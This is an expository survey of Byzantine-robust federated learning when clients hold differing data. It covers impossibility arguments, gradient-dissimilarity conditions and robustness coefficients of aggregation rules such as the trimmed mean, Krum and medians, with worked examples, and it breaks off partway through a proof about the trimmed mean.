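# Limits of Byzantine-Robust Learning When Clients Hold Different Data

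## The problem: learning from clients when some of them may lie

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with whoever holds them, such as phone owners, companies or hospitals. A central server keeps the model. Each participant, or client, uses its data to compute a numerical suggestion for improving the model and sends the server only that suggestion. The server combines the suggestions, and the process repeats. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check that a suggestion came from real data. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a good model even when some clients send false suggestions because of broken hardware, software bugs or malice.

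Much of the early theory assumed that all clients draw their data from the same source, but phones and hospitals do not. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) points out that nobody can distinguish a Byzantine client from an honest client whose loss is an outlier. For example, an attacker can send the same numbers as a hospital with unusual patients. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and mathematicians can calculate how much.

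### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. Each client i has a loss function ℓ_i(θ), which measures how badly the model fits that client's data. The gradient ∇ℓ_i(θ) is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps in the opposite direction.

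With n clients, round t of training goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model θ_t to every client.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient of its own loss at θ_t and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n vectors into a single vector R_t. In ordinary federated training R_t is their mean.
4. The server moves the model to θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γR_t, where γ is the step size, and the next round begins.

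In practice a client often computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, which is cheaper but adds noise.

Two constants, L and μ, bound how sharply a loss function curves. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward by at least μ in every direction, which gives it a single lowest point. For the one-dimensional loss ½a(θ − z)², both constants equal a and the lowest point is z. At a distance r from the lowest point, a loss with both properties exceeds its minimum by at least μr²/2 and at most Lr²/2. The ratio L/μ, called the condition number, is large when the loss is shaped like a long, narrow bowl, which makes gradient descent slow.

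The impossibility theorems remain relevant even though neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. If no algorithm can do better than some error on these simple, bowl-shaped losses, none can guarantee a lower error on a wider class of problems that includes them.

### What a Byzantine client may do

The term "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, who in 1982 described unreliable computers as generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors. A Byzantine client may send any vector. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also allows the Byzantine clients to know the server's method and the honest clients' vectors, and to work together. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes much the same assumptions and keeps the set of Byzantine clients fixed throughout training.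 Of the n clients, f are Byzantine. The server is trustworthy and may know f, or an upper limit on it, but not which clients are Byzantine. An attacker gains little by sending nothing, because the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model treats a missing vector as zero.

Few real attackers have all these powers. Researchers assume them anyway because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also covers every weaker fault, and system designers rarely know in advance which fault to expect.

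The plain mean fails against this attacker. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine client can force any weighted sum of the clients' vectors, with fixed non-zero weights, to equal any vector it chooses. To make the mean of n vectors equal U, the attacker sends nU minus the sum of the other vectors. For example, if four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4, an attacker who wants a mean of −10 sends 5 × (−10) − 10 = −60. The server then moves the model in the wrong direction, as far as the attacker chooses. Giving the attacker's vector a weight of zero would fix this, but the server would have to identify the attacker first.

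Corrupt clients can do damage without sending an obvious outlier like −60. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split a set of handwritten digits at random over 40 machines and corrupted two of them (5%). These two only computed gradients on wrong labels, with every digit y relabelled as 9 − y. This lowered the test accuracy of a simple classifier trained with the mean from 88.0% to 76.8%. When the server took the median of each coordinate instead of the mean, accuracy was 87.2%.

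### What robust training aims for

The server cannot sensibly try to minimise the average loss of all n clients, since a Byzantine client's "loss" may be an invention or may not exist. The usual target is the honest loss, the average over the set H of the n − f honest clients:

ℓ_H(θ) = (1/(n − f)) × (sum of ℓ_i(θ) over i in H).

An algorithm is (f,ε)-resilient if its output θ̂ satisfies ℓ_H(θ̂) − min ℓ_H ≤ ε, whichever f clients are Byzantine and whatever they send. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) use the same name in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* for a slightly different property, in which ε bounds the distance from θ̂ to the minimiser. They prefer distance because multiplying every loss by ten changes the gap in loss but not the minimiser. For smooth, strongly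 convex losses, the inequalities above convert a bound on either measure into a bound on the other.

Su and Vaidya showed that achieving ε = 0 is impossible in general, even when θ is a single number and all losses are convex. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) reports that they could instead minimize some weighted average of the honest losses, in which only n − 2f honest clients are sure of a non-negligible weight. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, only six of the eight honest clients have this guarantee, and the other two may get almost no weight.

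The standard defence changes only step 3 of the training round. An aggregation rule is the function F that the server uses to turn n vectors into one, and robust gradient descent uses an F that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. Common choices are the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. On the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and −60, with f = 1, both rules return 2. The honest mean is 2.5, so the attacker still has a small influence.

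A rule's quality depends on how large that leftover error is relative to the spread of the honest inputs. Here the squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the honest numbers is 1.25, so the ratio is 0.2. The rule's robustness coefficient κ is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible inputs. Papers use different symbols for these quantities, and they also call clients "workers", "machines" or "agents".

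| Symbol | Meaning | Written elsewhere as |
|---|---|---|
| f/n | Corrupted fraction: Byzantine clients divided by all clients | δ in Karimireddy and colleagues; α in Yin and colleagues |
| G | The variance of the honest clients' gradients around their mean is at most G² at every model | ζ in Karimireddy and colleagues |
| B | A looser condition: the variance may reach G² plus B² times the squared length of the honest loss's gradient | B |
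| κ | Robustness coefficient of an aggregation rule | ν in Gaucher and colleagues, who reserve κ for the condition number |

### Two scenarios, one set of messages

Nearly every proof of a limit in this field compares two situations in which the server receives identical messages but different clients are honest. The server must give the same answer in both, but the correct answers are far apart, so its answer is far from correct in at least one of them.

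The smallest case has two clients, one of them Byzantine. Client A answers every request as if its loss were ½θ², so it sends the gradient θ. Client B answers as if its loss were ½(θ − 10)², so it sends θ − 10. If A is honest, the best model is 0. If B is honest, the best model is 10. The server cannot tell which client is honest, because the Byzantine client behaves exactly as an honest client with that loss would. More rounds, or even the two complete loss functions, would not help, because the extra information would still be consistent with either client being honest. Any model the server outputs is at least 5 away from either 0 or 10, so its excess loss is at least 12.5 in at least one of the two cases.

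The 10 was arbitrary. If the two minimisers lie a distance D apart, the excess loss in one of the scenarios is at least D²/8. The attacker can make D as large as it likes, so no finite ε works. Liu and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that no deterministic algorithm is (f,ε)-resilient, for any ε, once f ≥ n/2. Randomising the output would not help the server. For every possible output the two excess losses add up to at least D²/4, so their expected values do too, and one of those expected values must be at least D²/8.

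With more clients, two separate groups of n − f clients each can be formed exactly when f is at least n/2. One group acts as if its minimum were at 0 and the other as if it were at D, and either group could be the honest one. Any remaining clients are Byzantine in both scenarios. For example, if three of six clients are Byzantine, the server receives three responses consistent with a minimum at 0 and three consistent with a minimum at D.

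The honest clients in this argument agree with each other perfectly, so the ceiling of one half comes from counting clients and has nothing to do with differing data. If all honest clients send the same vector and they form a majority, the server can take the vector that more than half of the clients sent. Karimireddy and colleagues note that recovery is then exact.

Suppose instead that honest clients can differ, and that three clients, one of them Byzantine, behave as if their losses were ½(θ − z)² with z equal to 0, 5 and 10. If the clients at 0 and 5 are honest, the honest loss has its minimum at 2.5. If the clients at 5 and 10 are honest, the minimum is at 7.5. The server's safest output is 5, which is 2.5 away from the minimum in either case and gives an excess loss of 3.125. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller excess loss from these messages, even though only a third of the clients,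 well under half, are Byzantine.

The damage is limited this time, but only because the honest clients are not too far apart. In both scenarios the honest gradients have variance 6.25, so G = 2.5. Stretch the three values to 0, 50 and 100 and the unavoidable miss becomes 25, with G growing in step. Without some bound on how much honest clients differ there would be no bound on the error, which is why every positive result in the field assumes one. (For some kinds of difference even the ceiling drops below one half, as Allouah and colleagues proved.)

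The argument holds only if the server has no evidence of its own. A server that held the entire training set could check the clients' answers, and Karimireddy and colleagues cite several methods that overcome differing data this way. These methods suit some uses, such as training on rented or volunteered computers, but ordinary federated learning is designed so that the server does not have the data.

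### Why identical data make the problem easier

"Identical data" in this literature usually means that clients draw their data points from the same distribution, not that they hold the same points. Honest clients' gradients then differ only because of sampling noise, and an attacker has only this noise to hide in. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a client can reduce the noise by averaging its gradient over a batch of random points, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size. A batch a hundred times larger therefore brings honest gradients ten times closer together. Averaging a client's gradients over successive rounds has a similar effect. As the honest gradients get closer together, an attacker must either send a vector near them, which does little harm, or send one that stands out.

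Yin and colleagues worked out how far this can go. Their notation differs from the one above: n is the number of samples on each machine, m is the number of machines, and α is the corrupted fraction. All nm samples come from one distribution, and the aim is to find the model that is best for that distribution, not just for the samples in hand. For the simplest such task, estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian whose standard deviation in each coordinate is a constant, they show that every algorithm has, with some constant probability, an error of order at least

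α/√n + √(d/(nm)).

The error here is a distance rather than a gap in loss. The second term is the ordinary error of estimating d numbers from nm samples, and it would be there without any attackers. The first term comes from corruption, and the proof again compares two scenarios, this time with probabilities. The data are Gaussian in both, but the means differ slightly, so a machine's n samples look a little different in one scenario than in the other. The Byzantine machines, an α fraction on average, can send data that exactly make up for this difference, so that the overall mixture of messages is the same in both scenarios. The two Gaussians become easier to tell apart as each machine holds more samples, and the largest separation between the means that this construction can hide is about 2ασ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation.

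For 100 machines with a fifth of them corrupted, in one dimension with σ = 1, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.01 when each machine has 100 samples, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 samples per machine, they fall to 0.002 and 0.001, so the same number of attackers has a tenth of the effect.

Existing algorithms come close to this limit. For strongly convex losses, and under a condition that rules out heavy-tailed gradients, Yin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a trimmed mean matches the limit's dependence on α, n and m up to logarithmic factors, for any corrupted fraction that stays a fixed margin below one half. Its dependence on d is worse. So when all clients draw data from the same distribution and attackers remain a minority, the harm they do tends to zero as each client collects more data.

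None of this applies when clients' data really differ. If the three clients at 0, 5 and 10 each held a million data points, or a billion, they could estimate their own minima very precisely, but the server would still be 2.5 away from the right answer in one of the two scenarios. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that its lower bound also doesn't depend on the number of samples per client. In the worst case, each client holds many copies of a single point, which differs from client to client, so extra samples add no information. Averaging over rounds doesn't help either, because a client with unusual data deviates in the same direction every round.

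Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into an attack that uses no false data. In their "mimic" attack, all the Byzantine clients copy whatever one honest client sends, so any filter that removes the copies may also remove the original. This is nearly harmless when clients have identical data, since the copied client is as representative as any other, but when their data differ, it counts one client's peculiarities several extra times in every round. They tested the attack with 5 attackers among 25 clients on Krum, an aggregation rule that picks the single vector closest to its neighbours. Krum reached 90% test accuracy when the clients had identical data and 37% when they did not. The undefended mean reached 93% on the same differing data.

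## Ways to measure how much honest clients differ

In the example with three clients at 0, 5 and 10, the unavoidable error grows as honest clients move apart. Stating a theorem about that error requires a number for how far apart they are. Researchers usually get this number by comparing the gradients that honest clients compute at the same model, since the server receives these gradients.

Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. The gradient variance at a model θ is

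V(θ) = (1/(n − f)) × (sum of ‖∇ℓ_i(θ) − ∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² over i in H).

The honest loss's gradient ∇ℓ_H(θ) is the mean of the honest clients' gradients, so V(θ) is the average squared distance of those gradients from their mean. The server can't compute V(θ) because the set H of honest clients is unknown. Any bound on V(θ) is therefore an assumption about the clients that the server can't check.

### Two conditions on the gradients

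Bounded gradient dissimilarity is the simpler assumption. For some constant G, and for every model θ,

V(θ) ≤ G².

(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity adds a term that changes with the model:

V(θ) ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².

Setting B = 0 gives the simpler condition back.

At the best model for the honest clients, θ\*, the gradient of the honest loss is zero, so the B² term disappears. The honest clients' gradients cancel out there, but they need not each be zero, since one client's gradient may point in the opposite direction to another's. The variance that remains, V(θ\*), is the heterogeneity at the optimum, and G² must be at least this large. Away from θ\*, the B² term allows the variance to grow with the size of the honest loss's gradient. If every client multiplies its loss by ten, G becomes ten times larger and B stays the same.

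Allouah and colleagues give an equivalent form, in which the average of ‖∇ℓ_i(θ)‖² over honest clients is at most G² + (1 + B²)‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖². A large B therefore allows honest clients to have large gradients that nearly cancel when averaged.

Take two honest clients with losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)². Their gradients are θ and 3θ − 12, the mean gradient is 2θ − 6, and the best model is θ\* = 3. Each gradient lies |θ − 6| away from the mean, so V(θ) = (θ − 6)². At the best model the clients send 3 and −3, which gives a variance of 9. At θ = 0 they send 0 and −12, and the variance is 36. (At θ = 6 they both send 6 and agree perfectly, although 6 is not the best model.)

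The (G,B) condition holds for this pair with G² = 18 and B² = 1/2, and also with G² = 10 and B² = 5/2. So G and B are not unique for a group of clients, and a smaller G can require a larger B. Here G² = 9 is too small for any B, because as θ moves slightly below 3, V(θ) rises in proportion to the distance from 3, while ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² rises only with the square of that distance.

### Least squares breaks the simpler condition

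In the three-client example, V(θ) was the same at every model because the clients' losses had the same curvature and their gradients differed by constants. Usually V(θ) changes with the model. Allouah and colleagues show that bounded gradient dissimilarity can fail even with two honest clients, one data point each, and no attackers.

The task is least-squares regression with a single parameter. A data point is a pair (x₁, x₂), the model predicts x₂ by θx₁, and the loss is ½(θx₁ − x₂)². One client holds (1, 0), so its loss is ½θ² and its gradient is θ. The other holds (0, 1). Its prediction is 0 whatever θ is, so its loss is always ½ and its gradient is always 0. The mean gradient is θ/2 and both clients are |θ|/2 away from it, which gives

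V(θ) = θ²/4.

The variance is 25 at θ = 10 and 2,500 at θ = 100, and no finite G bounds it for every θ. This pair satisfies the (G,B) condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² is also θ²/4.

The same problem arises beyond these two points. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), which studies training on a single machine, treats every data point as a separate loss. It shows that bounded variance generally fails for least squares when the data points' inputs span at least two directions, while a looser (G,B)-type growth condition still holds with finite constants.

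G becomes usable if we assume θ stays between −10 and 10, which gives G² = 25. If the range is −1,000 to 1,000 instead, G² is 250,000. The clients are the same in both cases, so G mostly measures the size of the range.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) also objects that the simpler condition can fail for clients with the same best model. The losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ² both have their minimum at 0, but their gradients are θ and 3θ, so V(θ) = θ² and again no finite G exists. These clients differ only in how steeply their losses rise, so a good measure of disagreement would not put them in the worst possible category.

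Bounded gradient dissimilarity holds for some useful models. In logistic regression, a standard classification method, gradients are bounded if the inputs are, so V(θ) is bounded too. Estimates from data confirm that the resulting G can still be very large.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) uses a much weaker variant that limits how much honest clients differ only at the starting model, where each honest client's gradient must be within ζ of the mean. Some finite ζ always exists, because there are finitely many clients and each has a finite gradient. However, ζ enters the convergence bounds, so the guarantee is weaker when clients' gradients differ greatly at the start.

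### Which problems satisfy the (G,B) condition

Allouah and colleagues prove that a broad class of problems satisfies the (G,B) condition, and they give values for both constants. Their Proposition 1 needs one new definition. A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant μ if, for every θ,

2μ(ℓ_H(θ) − min ℓ_H) ≤ ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².

The inequality requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum. Every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies it, and so do some losses with flat valleys. For example, the loss ½θ₁² in a model with two parameters satisfies it with μ = 1, even though θ₂ has no effect and every point with θ₁ = 0 is a minimum. Least-squares problems with more parameters than data points have valleys like this.

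The proposition assumes that each honest client's loss is convex and L_i-smooth, and that the honest loss is smooth and satisfies the PL inequality. Let L_max be the largest of the L_i. Then the (G,B) condition holds with

G² = 2V(θ\*) and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

The proof takes an arbitrary θ and bounds V(θ) from above:

1. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. So V(θ) is the average of ‖∇ℓ_i(θ)‖² over honest clients, minus ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².
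2. Split each client's gradient into the part it already has at the best model, ∇ℓ_i(θ\*), and the change since then, ∇ℓ_i(θ) − ∇ℓ_i(θ\*). Because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², ‖∇ℓ_i(θ)‖² is at most twice the squared length of the change plus 2‖∇ℓ_i(θ\*)‖². Averaged over the honest clients, the last term is 2V(θ\*), since their gradients at θ\* have mean zero.
3. For a convex, L_i-smooth loss, the squared length of the change is at most 2L_i times the height of ℓ_i(θ) above the tangent drawn at θ\*. Convexity keeps a loss above its tangents, so this height is never negative and L_max can safely replace L_i.
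4. Average these heights over the honest clients. The slopes of the tangents are the gradients at θ\*, which cancel, so only the gap ℓ_H(θ) − ℓ_H(θ\*) remains. The average squared change is therefore at most 2L_max times this gap.
5. By the PL inequality, the gap is at most ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖²/(2μ). The average squared change is therefore at most (L_max/μ)‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².

Doubling the bound from step 5, adding 2V(θ\*) from step 2 and subtracting ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² from step 1 gives

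V(θ) ≤ 2V(θ\*) + (2L_max/μ − 1)‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².

This G² is at most a factor of two too large, since any valid G² must be at least V(θ\*). B² can be much further off, because it is a worst-case upper bound rather than a measurement of a particular group of clients. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), L_max = 1 and μ = ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough. For the losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)², it gives B² = 2, although ½ is enough with the same G² of 18.

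The slack is clearest when all clients have the same loss. Their gradients are then identical, so G = B = 0 is enough. But the formula can't return a B² below 1, because L_max is never smaller than μ. If L_max/μ is 1,000, it returns 1,999. The formula uses only the steepest client's curvature and the PL constant of the average loss, without comparing clients, so it measures how much clients with those curvatures could disagree in the worst case.

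Gaucher and colleagues quote a slightly smaller worst case, 2(L/μ − 1), for L-smooth local losses and a strongly convex honest loss. One way to derive it is to subtract the mean gradient before making the split in step 2. The bound is correctly zero for identical losses with L = μ, but it is still 1,998 when the condition number L/μ is 1,000.

### Where the (G,B) condition fails

The PL inequality enters the proof only in step 5. Without it, steps 1 to 4 still limit the variance, but in terms of how far the honest loss is above its minimum instead of how steep it is. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, build a general condition on this idea, which they call expected smoothness. In the notation used here, it requires constants A, B′ and C such that the average of ‖∇ℓ_i(θ)‖² is at most

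2A(ℓ_H(θ) − inf ℓ_H) + B′‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² + C,

where inf ℓ_H is the greatest lower limit of the honest loss, which the loss may approach without reaching. Dropping the first term leaves the equivalent form of the (G,B) condition, with B′ = 1 + B² and C = G². Khaled and Richtárik were studying the randomness of gradients in ordinary training, not attackers, but the algebra is the same. They show that smooth losses with lower limits satisfy expected smoothness under mild conditions on the sampling, even if the losses are not convex, and that a problem with only two functions can violate the (G,B) form.

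Such a failure is easy to construct if one client's loss can be non-convex. Suppose two honest clients have the losses θ² and −θ² + √(1 + θ²). Their average is ½√(1 + θ²), a convex loss with its minimum at 0 and a slope that never exceeds ½ in magnitude. Far from 0, the clients' gradients are roughly 2θ and −2θ, so V(θ) grows without limit while ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² stays below ¼, and no finite G and B are enough. The example is artificial because the second loss falls towards minus infinity, which real training losses don't do.

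*Distributed Stochastic Optimization under a General Variance Condition* (2023) has an example without this defect, though it concerns random noise in one machine's gradient instead of differences between clients. The loss is log(1 + e^θ), whose slope is always below 1, and the variance of the noise equals the loss. As θ grows, the variance exceeds any bound of the form G² + B²·(slope)².

### Comparing curvatures directly

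Gaucher and colleagues replace the worst-case B with a measure that does compare clients. The Hessian ∇²ℓ_i(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of client i's loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Pairwise Hessian similarity requires that, at every model, the Hessians of any two honest clients differ by at most Δ in operator norm. The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a unit vector.

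If the local losses are convex and the honest loss is μ-strongly convex, the (G,B) condition then holds with the same G² = 2V(θ\*) and with

B² = 2Δ²/μ².

At θ\*, client i's gradient differs from the mean by ∇ℓ_i(θ\*). Between θ\* and θ, this difference changes at a rate set by the difference between the client's Hessian and the average Hessian, which is at most Δ. So at θ the client's gradient is at most ‖∇ℓ_i(θ\*)‖ + Δ‖θ − θ\*‖ from the mean gradient. Squaring this with (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² and averaging over clients gives V(θ) ≤ 2V(θ\*) + 2Δ²‖θ − θ\*‖². By strong convexity, ‖θ − θ\*‖ is at most ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖/μ, which finishes the proof.

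Suppose that μ = 1 and L_max = 100. Proposition 1 gives B² = 199 regardless of how similar the clients are. The similarity bound gives 2 if the clients' Hessians differ by at most Δ = 1, and 0 if the Hessians are identical. But it grows with the square of Δ, so it exceeds the bound from Proposition 1 once Δ is above about 10, and it reaches 20,000 at Δ = 100. The similarity bound is therefore the better choice only when the clients' curvatures are known to be close.

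Least squares also shows which differences between clients each constant measures. The Hessian of a client's least-squares loss depends on its inputs but not its labels. If two hospitals treat the same mix of patients but symptoms relate to outcomes differently at each, their Hessians match, so B can be 0 and G measures all their disagreement. If their patients differ but one linear rule predicts every outcome exactly, that rule is the best model for both, so G can be 0 and B measures the difference in patients. Real hospitals presumably differ in both ways.

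Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, work this out for linear regression with random data. Each honest client i has its own true parameters θ_i\*, produces labels from them with some noise, and draws τ fresh samples in every round. They average the gradient variance over the rounds and find that, with high probability and up to constant factors, it satisfies a (G,B)-type bound in which

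- G² is the average of ‖θ_i\* − θ_j\*‖² over all pairs of honest clients, plus a noise term that shrinks like 1/τ;
- B² is of order 1/τ.

More data per client therefore makes B small but doesn't change the distances between the true parameters. Gaucher and colleagues' bound also shrinks with more data when all clients sample from one distribution. With m samples per client, Δ shrinks roughly like 1/√m, so B² shrinks like 1/m.

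Toso and colleagues argue that constants fixed in advance give needlessly pessimistic guarantees, even for least squares. But their small B depends on the strong assumption that every client's inputs have the identity matrix as their covariance, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale everywhere. This removes the differences in inputs that would make B large. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) violate the assumption, since one client's input is always 1 and the other's is always 0. More data of the same kind would not bring their curvatures closer together.

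### When one model suits everyone

If the (G,B) condition holds with G = 0, then V(θ\*) = 0 and every honest client's gradient is zero at the best model. For convex losses this means that θ\* minimises each honest client's loss separately as well as the average. The clients can still hold very different data, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. (A related condition, redundancy of the loss functions, makes its demand on the minimisers instead of the gradients.)

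As training approaches θ\*, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so the differences between them shrink too, and an attacker has less room to pass off a harmful gradient as an honest one. Training can then reach the exact optimum despite the attackers, if B and the fraction of corrupted clients are small enough.

Researchers disagree about how often G = 0 in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues connect this condition with over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the clients' data at once, and expect it to hold in most realistic settings. Khaled and Richtárik call the same requirement quite strong and say it typically fails in distributed training, where clients' losses can be very different.

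Model size alone doesn't determine whether G is small. Suppose one client holds the point (1, 0) and another holds (1, 1), so the same input has two labels. The gradients are θ and θ − 1, the best model is ½, and V(θ\*) = ¼. A bigger model wouldn't help, because any model given only the input must make the same prediction for both clients. Large neural networks can fit a wide range of data, so G may well be small when clients mostly agree on labels. But it stays above zero when clients label the same inputs differently, as in next-word prediction on phones, where people continue the same text in different ways.

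The table lists the conditions, with a violation of each. Where it gives two losses, they belong to two honest clients.

| Condition | What it permits | A problem that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded gradient dissimilarity: V(θ) ≤ G² | Honest gradients that differ by a limited amount at every model | Least squares with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), where V(θ) = θ²/4 |
| (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity: V(θ) ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² | Disagreement that grows with the slope of the honest loss | θ² and −θ² + √(1 + θ²), whose gradients grow but nearly cancel |
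| The same with G = 0 | Different losses that share a best model | ½θ² and ½(θ − 10)², whose gradients at the best model are 5 and −5 |
| Assumptions of Proposition 1: convex, smooth local losses and a PL honest loss | Any differences in curvature and in best models, at the price of a large B | log(1 + e^(−θ)) for every client, which has no minimum and flattens out too fast for the PL inequality (the clients agree, so the (G,B) condition holds anyway) |
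| Pairwise Hessian similarity: Hessians within Δ of each other | Best models that lie far apart, if the losses curve alike | ½θ² and θ⁴, whose second derivatives are 1 and 12θ² |
| Expected smoothness | Disagreement that grows with the height of the honest loss above its lower limit | θ² and −θ² + √(1 + θ²) again, since V(θ) grows like θ² and the honest loss only like θ |
| Dissimilarity bounded at the starting model only | Any disagreement elsewhere | None, since some finite ζ always exists |

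## The smallest error of a single aggregation step

In each round the server can only estimate the mean of the honest vectors. The robustness coefficient κ measures the squared error of that estimate relative to the variance of the honest vectors.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, make this comparison precise. An aggregation rule F is (f,κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, x_n and every set S of n − f clients,

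‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/(n − f)) × (sum of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over i in S),

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors from S. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of those vectors, and the smallest κ that always works is the rule's robustness coefficient.

The inequality has to hold for every S because any n − f clients might be the honest ones. In the earlier example with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and −60, the trimmed mean returned 2, and the ratio was 0.2 with the client at −60 Byzantine. If the client at 4 is Byzantine instead, the honest mean is −13.5, the honest variance is 721.25 and the squared error is 240.25, so the ratio is about 0.333. The server's error grows from 0.5 to 15.5, but the ratio grows much less because the honest clients are also much further apart.

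### Why κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f)

Allouah and colleagues prove the limit with a two-scenario argument. Suppose that n − f clients send 0 and the other f send 1.

1. If all the clients that sent 0 are honest, the honest variance is zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero for any κ, so the server must output exactly 0.
2. The honest group could instead consist of the f clients that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Its mean is f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
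3. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it outputs 0 again. Its squared error in the second case is f²/(n − f)², and dividing by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, suppose the server receives eight zeros and two ones. If the Byzantine clients sent the ones, the honest values are all zero and have no variance, so a robust rule must output 0. If the Byzantine clients instead sent two of the zeros, the honest clients sent six zeros and two ones, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. The same output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3 for every rule.

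The Byzantine clients in the second case only send 0, the most common value, so the error comes entirely from the server ignoring two unusual honest clients. Randomising the rule doesn't help, because the output in the first case must still be 0 for the expected squared error to be zero.

The limit is close to f/n when Byzantine clients are rare and grows quickly as they approach half of all clients. With 100 clients, it is about 0.01 for one Byzantine client, 0.125 for ten, 0.5 for 25 and 24.5 for 49. At f = n/2 no finite κ works, which is consistent with the ceiling of one half.

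For three clients, one of them Byzantine, the limit f/(n − 2f) is 1, and the ordinary median reaches it. Call the three numbers a ≤ b ≤ c, so that the median is b. If a and b come from the honest clients, the squared distance from b to their mean is ((b − a)/2)², which is also their variance, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 1. The same holds for b and c. If a and c are the honest values, b lies between them and the ratio is at most 1. The limit therefore can't be improved in this case. For larger groups, the coefficients that researchers have proved for actual rules are higher than the limit.

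### How close the common rules come

The table lists the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove for four common rules, along with the coefficient for a newer rule from Gaucher and colleagues. The last two columns evaluate each formula at corrupted fractions of 1% and 20%.

| Rule | What the server outputs | Proven κ | n = 100, f = 1 | n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | In each coordinate, the mean after dropping the f largest and f smallest values | (6f/(n − 2f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.062 | 2.67 |
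| Krum | The received vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, itself included | 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.06 | 8 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors | 4 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.08 | 7.11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value in each coordinate | 4 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.08 | 7.11 |
| Huber-type rule | An estimate that the server improves over several passes, shortening long differences | 2f/(n − 3f), for f < n/3 | 0.021 | 1 |
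| Limit for any rule | | f/(n − 2f) | 0.010 | 0.33 |

(Gaucher and colleagues print larger coefficients for the trimmed mean and Krum, with 6f instead of f inside the brackets. The table follows the 2023 proofs, which use a version of Krum that ignores the f furthest vectors instead of f + 1.)

These formulas are upper bounds on each rule's true coefficient and can be far above it. For three clients, one of them Byzantine, the formula for the median gives 16, but the true value is 1.

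More importantly, when attackers are rare, the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero with f/n, as the limit does. Krum's coefficient never drops below 6, and those of the two medians never drop below 4, however few attackers there are. Allouah and colleagues show that the true coefficients of these three rules also stay above a positive constant, so this is not just a weakness of the proofs.

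Suppose that of 100 honest clients, 50 send −1 and 50 send +1, and a single Byzantine client also sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1. With 51 values of +1 and 50 of −1, both medians and Krum return 1. Their squared error equals the honest variance, so κ is at least 1 for these three rules, while the lower limit for any rule is 1/99. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/99, or about 0.01. An odd number of honest clients can't split evenly, which somewhat lowers the ratio of squared error to variance for the other three rules, but never below 1/3.

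Robust aggregation rules can have large errors even without Byzantine clients. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of honest clients send either −1 or +1, split almost evenly. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return −1 or +1. These rules are designed to return a typical vector, and when clients hold different data, there may be no client whose vector is close to the average.

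The trimmed mean does better because it still averages most of the honest values. The proof treats one coordinate at a time and measures every value by its deviation from the honest mean:

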